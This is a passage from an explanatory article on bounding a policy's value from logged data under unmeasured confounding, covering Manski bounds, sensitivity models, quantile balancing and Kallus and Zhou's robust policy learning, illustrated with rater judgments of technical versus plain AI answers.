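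Comparing an answer with the reference is easier because it only requires a lower bound above 0.5. The lower bound is at most e, the share of raters who saw the answer, so it can exceed 0.5 only if more than half of the raters saw that answer. The bounds are therefore most informative about policies that behave much like the system that collected the data.

### Choosing a policy anyway

The company still has to ship a policy, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody can say which option is better. Two of these rules need no probabilities for the possible worlds. Maximin picks the policy whose worst possible value is highest. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same world.

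If the company must give everyone the same style, maximin selects technical answers, because their worst-case value is 0.39 and that of plain answers is 0.38. Minimax regret also selects technical answers. Their largest possible regret is 0.88 − 0.39 = 0.49, compared with 0.89 − 0.38 = 0.51 for plain answers. Both rules therefore select the worse policy, which is worth 0.10 less than plain answers. They limit the possible loss from a wrong choice but do not make the right choice more likely in any particular world.

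The rules can disagree when one answer appeared more often than the other. Suppose the log had looked like this:

| | Technical | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who saw it | 80% | 20% |
| Win rate among them | 50% | 90% |
| Range for its value | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Largest possible regret | 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 | 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42 |

Maximin now selects technical answers, while minimax regret selects plain ones. With two options, minimising the largest regret means choosing the range with the higher midpoint. Maximin depends only on the lower ends of the ranges, which favours whatever the old system showed most.

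The company could also mix the two styles, which is easy for a language model because its policy is already a set of probabilities. Suppose, with the original log, that a share s of answers is plain. The company loses at most (1 − s) × 0.49 if plain answers are better, and at most s × 0.51 if technical answers are better. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.49. Minimax regret therefore recommends 51% technical and 49% plain answers, which roughly halves the largest possible regret, to 0.25. Maximin still recommends technical answers for everyone, because any share of plain answers would lower the worst case. Manski defends mixing as a way to diversify.

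These calculations treat the win rates in the log as exact. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies the case where the data are a noisy sample, and its results make it hard to single out one best rule. It models the data as normally distributed and judges each rule by its average performance over possible samples.

They first ask whether any rules are clearly bad, meaning that another rule does at least as well in every world and better in some. If the data can leave the better option in doubt, no rule is clearly bad, not even one that ignores the data. This is because two worlds can generate the same data but favour opposite options, so a change that helps in one hurts in the other.

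Maximin fares badly because, under a mild condition, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin rule. For example, if the company already knew the value of its plain answers, this rule would keep them however well technical answers did in the ratings. Minimax regret rules respond to the data, but when the range is wide compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. All of them randomise for some samples, and they can give quite different mixtures for the same sample. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the rule that randomises least often, since policymakers may dislike treating similar people differently. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead squares the regret to give large losses more weight, and finds that the best rule then always mixes, however narrow the range.

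### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Many researchers think such bounds have little practical use. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says they are often uninteresting in practice because the range for the difference between two treatments often includes zero. (When each person receives exactly one of the two treatments, the range always includes zero.) *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the minimax-regret policies that Manski derives from such bounds as "highly conservative".

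This complaint looks reasonable in the running example. For technical answers to be worth only 0.39, the router must have sent one to every rater who would have preferred it. The real router knew only raters' professions, and it sent a plain answer to one expert in five. Matching people to answers perfectly is hard even on purpose, yet the bounds give a perfect match as much weight as a slight mismatch. An analyst usually knows enough about the system to rule out a perfect match.

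Manski replies that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that researchers who find a wide range should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. The range also provides a baseline. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. For the company's log, the sequence might look as follows.

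| Assumption about raters who saw the other style | Technical | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| They would like this style no more than those who saw it | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| They would like it exactly as much | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A reader who suspects that the router was set up to please people might accept the second row and reject the third, and in this example would be right to do so. Only an assumption about people who never saw a technical answer turns the range of 0.39 to 0.89 into the single figure of 0.78.

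Other assumptions use variation in how the system behaved. Suppose that in another week the router sent technical answers to all the experts and 60% of the lay raters. A log of 1,000 judgments would then contain 800 technical answers, of which 540 won, giving a range of 0.54 to 0.74. If the raters in both weeks had the same tastes on average, the value must lie in both weeks' ranges, which overlap from 0.54 to 0.74. The analyst can then conclude that technical answers beat the reference more often than not, which the first week's log could not establish. Econometricians call the overlap an intersection bound. It can be narrower than any of the individual ranges. In an example of Manski's, three doctors' records give ranges for patient survival of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, and the two wider ranges set both ends of the overlap, 0.5 to 0.6. If the company had hired new raters between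 the two weeks, the assumption of equal average tastes could easily be false.

An analyst can also get a precise answer by changing the question. For example, technical answers won 78% of the time among the raters who saw them, and reporting that requires no assumptions. Manski objects to changing the question when the original question matters more, as it does for a company that will give the policy to everyone.

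### Bounds from information theory

Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, claim to derive sharp bounds from the data without limits on the outcome and without a sensitivity parameter, a number that the analyst must supply to say how strong the confounding could be. Let P be the distribution of outcomes among people who received a treatment, and Q the distribution that would result if everyone received it. Their main theorem limits how far apart the two can be. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit is

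KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ log(1/e)

The people P describes make up a share e of the people Q describes, so no outcome can be more than 1/e times as probable under P as under Q. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so it can't exceed log(1/e). Jung and Kang prove similar limits for other measures of divergence, then search for the highest and lowest average outcome among all distributions Q within the limit.

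The theorem is correct and, like Manski's bounds, needs no sensitivity parameter and divides people into the same two groups. For a win rate, however, its bounds are wider than Manski's. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.78, the tightest of the five divergences that Jung and Kang consider (the χ² divergence) gives a range of 0.32 to 0.96, compared with Manski's 0.39 to 0.89. The extra values are impossible. A value of 0.35, for instance, would require technical answers to have a win rate of −8% among the raters who did not see them. The new bounds are not sharp because the divergence limit allows some distributions that do not fit the log, as well as all those that do.

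Jung and Kang also claim the advantage of allowing unbounded outcomes. Instead of known limits, they assume that P and Q are mutually absolutely continuous, which means that any outcome with zero probability under one also has zero probability under the other. This assumption restricts the possible outcomes for people who did not receive the treatment. If technical answers were certain to win with the raters who saw them, the assumption would imply that they win with everyone, whereas Manski's bounds would allow any value from 0.5 to 1.

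The assumption still doesn't give a finite upper bound when the outcome is unbounded. If scores have no maximum, and very high scores are rare but possible, the raters who did not see an answer might all have given it scores in that rare upper range. This is consistent with both the assumption and the divergence limit, and by moving those scores further up we can make the average as high as we like. Jung and Kang's formula for the upper bound is also infinite for each of their five divergences when the outcome has no upper limit. A program can still return a finite number, because the largest score in any sample is finite, but the result depends on how large that score happened to be. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes a bounded loss function, which excludes this case.

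The estimated intervals contained the true effects in two experiments. One used simulated data with occasional extreme outcomes, and the other used a benchmark built from a trial of home visits to infants, with 20 of 25 background variables hidden. Both experiments cover only particular patterns of confounding, whereas a bound that assumes nothing about the confounder has to hold for every pattern that could have produced the data.

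## Bounds that limit the confounder's influence on which responses are shown

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst accepts that there may be an unrecorded confounder, assumes a limit on how strongly it could have influenced which responses raters saw, and calculates the range of policy values under that limit. The range of 0.39 to 0.89 allows for the company's router having matched raters to answers perfectly, while the single figure of 0.78 assumes that it ignored their tastes altogether. Few analysts would believe either extreme, and the limit lets them assume something in between. Repeating the calculation with stricter and looser limits shows how much confounding there could be before a conclusion no longer holds.

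The method dates from the debate over smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. A year later Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association, which seemed unlikely. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount this in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, along with a more recent case. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer, but four years later a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. Zhao and colleagues think the most likely reason for the discrepancy is that people who take vitamins tend to be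 healthier and better off to begin with.

### Measuring the confounder's strength

The two standard models define the limit in terms of odds. As in the previous section, let e be the nominal propensity of one kind of answer, and let e(u) be the true propensity for raters with the unrecorded trait u. In the running example, experts have an 80% chance of seeing a technical answer (odds of 4), and lay raters have a 20% chance (odds of 1/4).

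Paul Rosenbaum, one of the two statisticians who introduced the propensity score, proposed a model in 1987 that compares two raters with the same record. Their odds of seeing the answer may differ by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] / [e(u′) / (1 − e(u′))] ≤ Γ, for any two values u and u′

If Γ is 1, all raters with the same record had the same chance of seeing the answer. The running example needs Γ = 16, since 4 divided by 1/4 is 16. This means that if exactly one of an expert and a lay rater saw a technical answer, it was the expert in 16 cases out of 17. Rosenbaum's model is most natural in studies that match people in pairs, such as an analysis of raters who submitted the same prompt but saw different answers.

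The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares the true odds with the nominal odds:

1/Γ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

Half of all raters saw a technical answer, so the nominal odds are 1 and the running example needs only Γ = 4. Readers of a published Γ value therefore need to know which model it belongs to. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every rater's odds are within a factor of 4 of the nominal odds, then any two raters' odds are within a factor of 16 of each other. They also prove that, in the other direction, a limit of 16 in Rosenbaum's model guarantees only a limit of 16 in the marginal one.

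The example reaches the square root, 4, because the groups are the same size. When group sizes differ, one small group with unusual odds can determine Γ for the whole log. If only 10% of raters were experts, 26% of raters would see a technical answer, and the experts' odds would be 11.4 times the nominal odds. The marginal model would then need Γ = 11.4, while Rosenbaum's would still need 16.

Neither model limits how strongly the trait affects judgments or requires the analyst to say what the trait is. It could be a combination of many traits. The rest of this section mostly uses the marginal model because it starts from the nominal propensity, which an analyst can estimate from the log.

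### The range for a yes/no label

An analyst who knew the trait would weight each judgment by 1/e(u) instead of 1/e. The marginal model limits the ratio of these two weights, e/e(u), to between

c₋ = e + (1 − e)/Γ and c₊ = e + Γ(1 − e)

Let h_win be the average ratio among technical answers that won, and h_loss the average among those that lost. As before, μ is the win rate among raters who saw a technical answer. The policy value is then

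V = μ · h_win

The correct weights have to make the raters who saw a technical answer representative of all raters, so the ratios must average 1 across wins and losses together:

μ · h_win + (1 − μ) · h_loss = 1

It follows that V also equals 1 − (1 − μ) · h_loss. Putting the smallest and largest ratios into both expressions for V gives

max{c₋μ, 1 − c₊(1 − μ)} ≤ V ≤ min{c₊μ, 1 − c₋(1 − μ)}

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, give an equivalent formula for m, the win rate that technical answers would have had among the raters who saw something else:

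max{μ/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − μ)} ≤ m ≤ min{Γμ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Γ}

This version is easier to interpret. It assumes that if the raters who saw something else had seen a technical answer, their win rate would have been between 1/Γ and Γ times that of the raters who did see one. The same holds for loss rates. With Γ = 1 the range shrinks to μ, and as Γ grows it approaches Manski's bounds.

For the company's log, with e = 0.5 for both styles, the formulas give the following ranges.

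| Γ | Chance that a rater saw a technical answer | Value of technical answers | Value of plain answers | Technical minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.725 to 0.817 | 0.700 to 0.800 | −0.075 to 0.117 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.670 to 0.835 | 0.640 to 0.820 | −0.150 to 0.195 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.488 to 0.863 | 0.475 to 0.850 | −0.363 to 0.388 |
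| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.390 to 0.890 | 0.380 to 0.880 | −0.490 to 0.510 |

An analyst who chose Γ = 2 would get bounds that exclude 0.60, the true value of technical answers. The formula is correct, but the router changed the odds by a factor of 4, which exceeds the assumed limit of 2. A sensitivity analysis cannot detect this error, since the log looks the same whatever the strength of the confounding.

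The range for technical answers first includes 0.60 at about Γ = 2.64, well before 4, because the router can bias the estimate only as far as the trait predicts judgments, and profession predicts them imperfectly. Of the raters who would prefer a technical answer to the reference, 65% saw one, compared with 27.5% of those who would not. The second group's odds of seeing one are 2.64 times lower than the nominal odds. Zhao and colleagues define the marginal model using the judgment itself as the trait, so by their definition the confounding in the example has a strength of 2.64. The two definitions give the same range for any chosen Γ, but the choice of definition matters when someone argues that a particular Γ is realistic.

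Each end of the range is the value in a possible world that would have produced the company's log. At Γ = 4, the upper end (0.8625 before rounding) is the value in the earlier world where the group that liked technical answers best seldom saw them. The lower end is the value in a world where technical answers win 97.5% of the time in the group that mostly sees them and never win in the other group.

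To bound the difference between technical and plain answers, the table's last column pairs the worst case for each with the best case for the other. That could exaggerate the uncertainty if the two cases in a pair required different confounders. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, prove that in the marginal model a single confounder can produce both at once, so the last column is also as narrow as possible.

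In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) handle policies that mix several kinds of response by averaging the ranges for each kind, weighted by how often the policy gives it. They then use the result to train policies. If the company chose between the two styles by coin toss, the range at Γ = 2 would be 0.655 to 0.828, just above the true value of 0.65.

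### Tipping points

Analysts rarely know Γ, so they often report its tipping point, the smallest Γ at which a conclusion no longer follows.

The conclusion that technical answers beat the reference more often than not fails when the lower end of their range reaches 0.5. With e = 0.5, that happens when m falls to 1 − μ, meaning that the raters who saw plain answers would have rejected technical ones as often as the other raters preferred them. Technical answers would then lose μ/(1 − μ) times as often among the raters who saw plain answers as among the others, so the tipping point is 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. The conclusion would still hold if a confounder tripled some raters' odds of seeing a technical answer and cut others' to a third.

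The conclusion that technical answers beat plain ones is much more fragile. It fails when the bottom of the technical range meets the top of the plain one:

0.89 − 0.11Γ = 0.88 − 0.12/Γ

The solution is Γ = 12/11, or about 1.09. A trait that raised some raters' chance of seeing a technical answer from 50% to 52%, and lowered others' to 48%, would be enough to make the ranking uncertain. The company's choice of what to ship depends on this ranking, which is in fact wrong. (Both tipping points come from applying the formulas to the invented log, not from a published study.)

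A conclusion can be true even if its tipping point is low and the real confounding exceeds it. The router's strength of 4 is above the tipping point of 3.5, yet technical answers do beat the reference, with a value of 0.60. Even an analyst who knew that Γ was 4 could not have established this from the log.

Sampling error lowers tipping points further. With 500 judgments of technical answers, the 95% interval for μ extends down to about 0.744. Replacing 0.78 with 0.744 gives a tipping point of 0.744/0.256, or about 2.9. Technical answers' lead of 0.02 over plain answers is smaller than the sampling error, so with a log of 1,000 judgments the ranking would be uncertain even without confounding.

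For more complicated logs, Zhao and colleagues randomly resample the data many times, calculate the range for each sample, and use a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. Dorn and colleagues show that ordinary standard errors are enough for their estimates of the bounds, so they don't need repeated sampling.

### Sharp bounds and quantile balancing

Dorn and Guo show that the method of Zhao and colleagues gives a wider range than its assumptions require, which makes conclusions look more fragile than they are.

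The older method chooses a true propensity for each judgment separately, anywhere within the limits, so as to make the weighted average as low or as high as possible. In the company's log at Γ = 2, the limits on the weight 1/e(u) are 1.5 and 3. Giving every technical win a weight of 1.5 and every loss a weight of 3 yields

(0.78 × 1.5) / (0.78 × 1.5 + 0.22 × 3) = 0.64

The upper end, calculated the same way, is 0.88, so the range is 0.64 to 0.88, which is wider than the sharp range of 0.67 to 0.835. The extra values are impossible. Half of the raters saw a technical answer, so the correct weights must average 2 to represent all the raters, but the weights that give 0.64 average only 1.83.

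The fault can become much worse when the log records something that predicts the outcome. In Dorn and Guo's example, a recorded variable x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a coin flip decides who receives the treatment, and the outcome is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. For rater data, x could be the difficulty of the prompt and the outcome a graded score. At Γ = 2, the sharp range for the average outcome under treatment is −0.27 to 0.27. The older range is wider by a factor of at least √(σ² + 1), so it covers at least −0.85 to 0.85 when σ = 3 and widens without limit as σ grows.

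To see why, suppose that people with a positive x had a two-thirds chance of treatment and everyone else had a one-third chance. These propensities are within the limit for Γ = 2, so the older method allows them. But they imply that two thirds of the people with a positive x were treated, when in the data half were. A sharp method must exclude every such contradiction, so the weights have to represent the whole population separately at every value of x. If x is continuous, this requires infinitely many constraints. Tan identified these constraints in 2006 but thought it impractical to impose them all.

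Dorn and Guo found that one constraint is enough. They worked out which confounder would push the average outcome as high as possible. At each value of x, that confounder makes the people with the highest outcomes least likely to appear in the treated data, so they need the largest weight and everyone else needs the smallest. For the ratios e/e(u) to average 1, a share 1/(Γ + 1) of the treated people must have the largest weight, which is the top third when Γ = 2. The cutoff is therefore the Γ/(Γ + 1) quantile of the outcome, the value below which that share of the outcomes at that x fall. To push the average as low as possible, the people with the lowest outcomes need the largest weight, and the cutoff is the 1/(Γ + 1) quantile.

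Quantile balancing turns this into a practical method. The analyst estimates the quantile at each x, then searches for the highest weighted average as before, but accepts only weights that leave the population average of the estimated quantile unchanged. If the estimated quantiles are right, the range converges to the sharp one as the data grow. With enough data, errors in the quantiles can make the range too wide but not too narrow, provided that the nominal propensities are right. This is because the weights for the real worst case leave the population average of any function of x unchanged, including a badly estimated quantile. The search can therefore still choose those weights, so its answer is at least as extreme as the real worst case. The range always lies inside the older one.

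For a yes/no label, every quantile is 0 or 1, so the analyst can skip this step, apply the formula from the previous subsection to each prompt, and average the results. Dorn and colleagues build estimators for this case that give a valid range in large samples if either the win rates or the nominal propensities are correct.

Recording the prompt can narrow the range even when it removes none of the confounding. Suppose technical answers always beat the reference on half the prompts and win 56% of the time on the other half, for the same overall win rate of 78%. On each prompt, half the raters saw a technical answer. At Γ = 2, the range averaged over prompts is 0.71 to 0.835, compared with 0.67 to 0.835 for the pooled log. On the prompts where technical answers always won, there are no losses that a confounder could make more common.

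This advantage carries a risk when few raters have judged an answer. With any finite Γ, an answer that never lost among the raters who saw it gets a value of exactly 1 for everyone, with no range, even if only five raters saw it. Five wins are weak evidence for that value. The formula treats the win rates as exact, so analysts need enough judgments per prompt, or a model that shares information between prompts.

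Limiting Γ also gives a finite range when scores have no maximum, which Manski's bounds cannot do. For normally distributed scores, Dorn and Guo show that confounding at Γ = 2 could raise or lower the estimated difference between two treatments by up to 0.55 times the standard deviation that remains after accounting for the recorded variables.

Their analysis of union membership shows that sharp bounds can change a study's conclusion. Among 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978, union members earned about 26% more than comparable non-members. Economists suspected that skill, which the survey recorded only in part, led to union jobs and higher wages. At Γ = 2, quantile balancing still gave a statistically significant benefit, while the older method's confidence interval included zero.

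However, the narrower intervals can miss the true range too often in small samples. In one set of simulations with 500 observations each, the 90% intervals from a correctly specified version of quantile balancing contained the true range about 85% of the time, while the older method's intervals always contained it.

### Limiting the average strength instead of the maximum

A single small group can make Γ large, and some plausible confounders have no finite Γ. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives an example in which the confounder is a normally distributed trait and each extra unit multiplies the odds of treatment by the same factor. Very high or very low values are rare but always possible, so no limit on the odds ratio holds for everyone. Expertise might work like this if it were a matter of degree.

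Their f-sensitivity model limits the average deviation. Let R(u) be the nominal odds divided by the true odds. Among the raters who saw the answer, R always averages 1, and without confounding it equals 1 for each of them. The analyst chooses a convex function f with f(1) = 0, such as f(t) = (t − 1)², and a limit ρ, and assumes that at each value of the recorded variables

average of f(R(u)) among raters who saw the answer ≤ ρ

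A matching condition applies to raters who did not see the response. In the running example, 80% of the raters who saw a technical answer are experts, with R = 1/4, and 20% are lay people, with R = 4. The average of (R − 1)² is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.25. In the example with the normally distributed trait, the average is finite even though R is unbounded.

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, limit the average square of the propensity ratio e/e(u) to at most Σ, and they average over the recorded variables as well. They derive the bounds for continuous outcomes. For a yes/no label without recorded variables the calculation is short. The bias V − μ is the covariance between the ratio and the label among raters who saw the answer, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. This gives

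μ − √((Σ − 1) · μ(1 − μ)) ≤ V ≤ μ + √((Σ − 1) · μ(1 − μ))

Where Manski's bounds are narrower, they apply instead.

The average-case model helps most when strong confounding affects few raters. Suppose a test team makes up 1% of the raters and gets technical answers 90% of the time, while everyone else gets them 50% of the time. Technical answers again win 78% of their judgments. The team's odds of getting a technical answer are 8.9 times the nominal odds, so the marginal model needs Γ = 8.9 and gives a range of 0.44 to 0.88. The average-case model needs only Σ = 1.0035 and gives a range of 0.755 to 0.805. For plain answers, which win 76% of their judgments, it gives a wider range of 0.68 to 0.84. The team rarely saw plain answers, so its few judgments of them need large weights, which count for more because the model squares the weights.

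The average-case model loses its advantage when confounding affects everyone. In the running example Σ is 1.56, and the average-case range for technical answers is 0.47 to 0.89. This is slightly wider than the marginal model's range of 0.488 to 0.863 at Γ = 4, because the average-case model also allows some raters to deviate by much more than a factor of 4. A limit on the average therefore suits a log in which most answers were shown at random and a small part came from staff testing or a personalisation trial, while a limit on the maximum is better for a log from a system that routes every user.

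Average limits have other drawbacks. It is easier to judge whether a trait could double someone's odds of seeing an answer than whether Σ could be 1.5. Average limits also give less exact bounds. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their main bounds are not always sharp. Zhang and Zhao's are sharp for each treatment, but subtracting them may give too wide a range for the difference between two treatments, which a company choosing between policies most needs to know.

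Ishikawa, He and Kanamori's *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2024) gives a way to estimate a lower bound on a policy's value under either kind of limit, so analysts can compare the two on the same log. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) group Rosenbaum's model, the marginal model and f-sensitivity models into one family. Each model limits how much the people who received a treatment can differ in the hidden trait from people in general, and the models vary only in how they measure that difference.

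### Limiting the effect on judgments as well

All of these models allow the hidden trait to determine judgments completely. The lower end of the range at Γ = 4 requires one group of raters who never prefer a technical answer and another who almost always do. Experts and lay people differ less, preferring the technical answer 90% and 30% of the time. An analyst who could justify a limit on the difference between groups would get a narrower range.

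In the running example, the bias is the experts' excess share among the raters who saw an answer, times the gap between the two groups' win rates. With a limit of Γ in the marginal model, the excess share can be at most (1 − e)(Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1). If the win rates of any two groups differ by at most d, then

|V − μ| ≤ d · (1 − e) · (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1)

With Γ = 4 and d = 0.6, the estimate of 0.78 can be wrong by at most 0.18, so the lower end of the range rises from 0.488 to 0.60, which is the true value. The tipping point for the claim that technical answers beat the reference rises from 3.5 to 29. The ranking of the two styles remains fragile. Even if no two groups' win rates differed by more than 0.2, this formula could guarantee that technical answers beat plain ones only up to about Γ = 1.2.

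One such model, by Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele, has separate sets of parameters for the confounder's association with the treatment and its association with the outcome. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) points out that Ding and VanderWeele's intervals are not always sharp and proposes an alternative. Zhang and Zhao warn that when a model has several parameters, the data often partly determine them, so an analyst who sets them freely may choose a combination that the data rule out.

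For rater data, the main difficulty is justifying a value of d, which must cover every trait that influenced what raters saw, including combinations of traits. If software assigned answers by job title, a small survey comparing professions could give a reasonable value. If the software learned each user's tastes from past votes, the relevant trait is close to the judgment itself, and d could be nearly 1. The limit on Γ would then have to provide almost all of the narrowing of the bounds.

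Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, find limits on odds ratios hard to interpret and prefer to limit the number of hidden types of people. They assume that outcomes within each type follow a normal distribution, which lets them separate the types statistically. Data on a job-training programme were consistent with two, three or four types. Assuming two types left only two possible values for the programme's average effect, 0.28 and 0.56, while assuming three or more gave a version of Manski's bounds.

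"Two kinds of rater" is easier to discuss than "Γ = 4", but the method works only if the types can be identified from the outcomes. One yes/no judgment per rater is not enough, because a 78% win rate could come from one type of rater or from several. The approach would suit graded scores better, or perhaps logs with many judgments from each rater.

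## Choosing the policy with the best worst case

A company that knows the range of possible values for a policy still needs a way to choose which policy to ship, especially when it has thousands of options that answer different prompts in different ways. Kallus and Zhou compare each policy with a baseline, the policy already in use, under the most damaging confounder that the marginal sensitivity model allows. They choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline, and keep the baseline if no policy has an advantage in its worst case.

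The method was designed for medicine, where a new rule for prescribing a drug should not leave patients worse off than the current standard of care. But it needs only a log of what each person received and the outcome, so it can also use rater data.

### How the method works

Let π₀ be the baseline. In the running example, suppose that the company currently gives everyone plain answers. The gain of a policy π is

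G(π) = V(π) − V(π₀)

(Kallus and Zhou use the negative of this, which they call regret.) An analyst who knew the true propensities could estimate the gain by weighting each judgment. With W_i equal to 1 if the answer in record i won, and ω_i the weight of that record, the estimate is

Ĝ(π; ω) = Σ_y [ Σ_i ω_i · (π(y | x_i) − π₀(y | x_i)) · W_i ] / [ Σ_i ω_i ]

where the sums over i cover the records in which the rater saw response y. A record matters only if the new policy and the baseline would give that response with different probabilities.

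The correct weights are the inverses of the true propensities, which nobody knows. If e_i is the nominal propensity of the answer in record i, the sensitivity model implies that

1 + (1/e_i − 1)/Γ ≤ ω_i ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e_i − 1)

For the company's log at Γ = 2, these are the limits of 1.5 and 3 used earlier.

Dividing by the total weight matters because a confounder that doubled every weight would not change how answers compare. Without the division, the worst case would include such impossible scenarios. In ordinary policy learning, the division only reduces noise, but here it can change which policy has the best worst case, even with unlimited data.

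For each candidate policy, the inner problem is to find the weights within the limits that minimize the estimated gain. Giving a record more weight pulls the average towards that record's value. The average is therefore lowest when every record below it has the maximum weight and every record above it has the minimum. A program only has to sort the records and find the cutoff.

Suppose five technical answers received graded scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the weights can range from 1.5 to 3. With equal weights, the average is 6. It falls to 5.33 when the lowest score gets the maximum weight and the rest get the minimum, and to 5.14 when the lowest two get the maximum. If the third score gets the maximum weight as well, the average rises to 5.25, so the search can stop at 5.14. Kallus and Zhou prove that the average always has a single turning point, which makes the search fast even for a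 large log.

The outer problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case gain. The policy might be a logistic formula that turns features of the prompt into a probability of answering technically. The program finds the worst-case weights for the current formula, holds them fixed while it adjusts the formula slightly to increase the gain, and then finds the new worst-case weights. This process can get stuck at a local peak, so Kallus and Zhou ran it from 15 random starting points in their experiments. They returned the baseline if no run ended with a positive worst-case gain. They also give a version for decision trees that uses integer programming.

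### The improvement guarantee

If the true weights lie within the assumed limits, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More precisely, let π̂ be the learned policy and Ĝ_min its estimated worst-case gain. When there are two kinds of response, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) − V(π₀) ≥ Ĝ_min − (1/ν) · (B·K + 3) · √(2 log(20/δ) / n)

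B is a limit on the size of the outcomes, which is 1 for a win or a loss. ν is the smallest true propensity, so the theorem requires overlap for every value of the hidden trait. K depends on the complexity of the set of policies. If that set could fit any pattern, the search would find policies that only fit chance patterns in the log. Logistic formulas with a fixed number of features and decision trees of limited depth are simple enough for the theorem.

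If the baseline is one of the candidates, Ĝ_min can't be negative, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero. The theorem therefore rules out serious harm even when the value of neither policy is known. If Ĝ_min is well above zero, the theorem also shows that the chosen policy is better than the baseline.

However, the error term can be large. In the running example ν is 0.2, because lay raters had only a 20% chance of seeing a technical answer. Even if K were zero, the error term for 1,000 judgments at δ = 0.05 would be about 1.6, more than the whole range of a win rate. It falls below 0.05 only after about a million judgments. Errors in practice are usually much smaller than such theorems' bounds, but a company with a small log couldn't cite this theorem as proof of safety.

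Kallus and Zhou also prove that the learned policy's worst case approaches the best achievable worst case as the log grows. If the analyst has to estimate the nominal propensities, errors in those estimates loosen both guarantees.

### The choice between technical and plain answers

With plain answers as the baseline, the worst case for a switch to technical answers gives technical wins and plain losses the minimum weight, and technical losses and plain wins the maximum. The worst-case gain is

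0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22Γ) − 0.76Γ / (0.76Γ + 0.24)

At Γ = 1 this gain is the 0.02 difference in the log, so the method recommends technical answers. At Γ = 2 the gain is 0.64 − 0.86 = −0.22, so the method keeps plain answers. The gain reaches zero at about Γ = 1.06, slightly below the tipping point of 1.09 from the sharp bounds. Mixing the two kinds of answer doesn't help, because a policy that gave technical answers to only some raters would have a proportionally smaller gain or loss.

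Technical answers are really worth 0.10 less than plain ones, so an analyst who chose Γ = 1.05 would switch to the worse policy. The guarantee would not apply, because the router changed the odds by a factor of 4. Any Γ above 1.06, even one far below 4, leads to the right decision, but only because the baseline happened to be the better policy.

If the company had started with technical answers, the method would have kept them at every Γ. Plain answers do slightly worse in the log even before allowing for confounding, and allowing for it only lowers their worst case further. The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline would still hold, but the company would keep shipping the worse policy.

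### Simulations and the hormone-therapy study

In their main simulation, Kallus and Zhou generated 50 datasets of 200 people each. A hidden trait, whether the treatment would help that person, changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. They compared the robust policies with two policies whose methods assume no confounding. One was trained by ordinary inverse-propensity weighting, and the other was based on a causal forest, a machine-learning method that predicts how much each person would benefit. Both did worse than the robust policies. In a second simulation with three treatments, the search for the best policy was noisier.

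These simulations satisfied the sensitivity model by design. A harder test used data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy at the same time. Doctors had increasingly prescribed hormones after menopause to prevent heart disease because earlier observational studies suggested a benefit. The Initiative's observational study also found 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease among women who took them. But the researchers had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because women in it were developing more heart disease, and prescriptions then fell by 80%.

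One common explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better. Confounding could also have worked in the other direction, since doctors may have prescribed hormones to women with worse symptoms.

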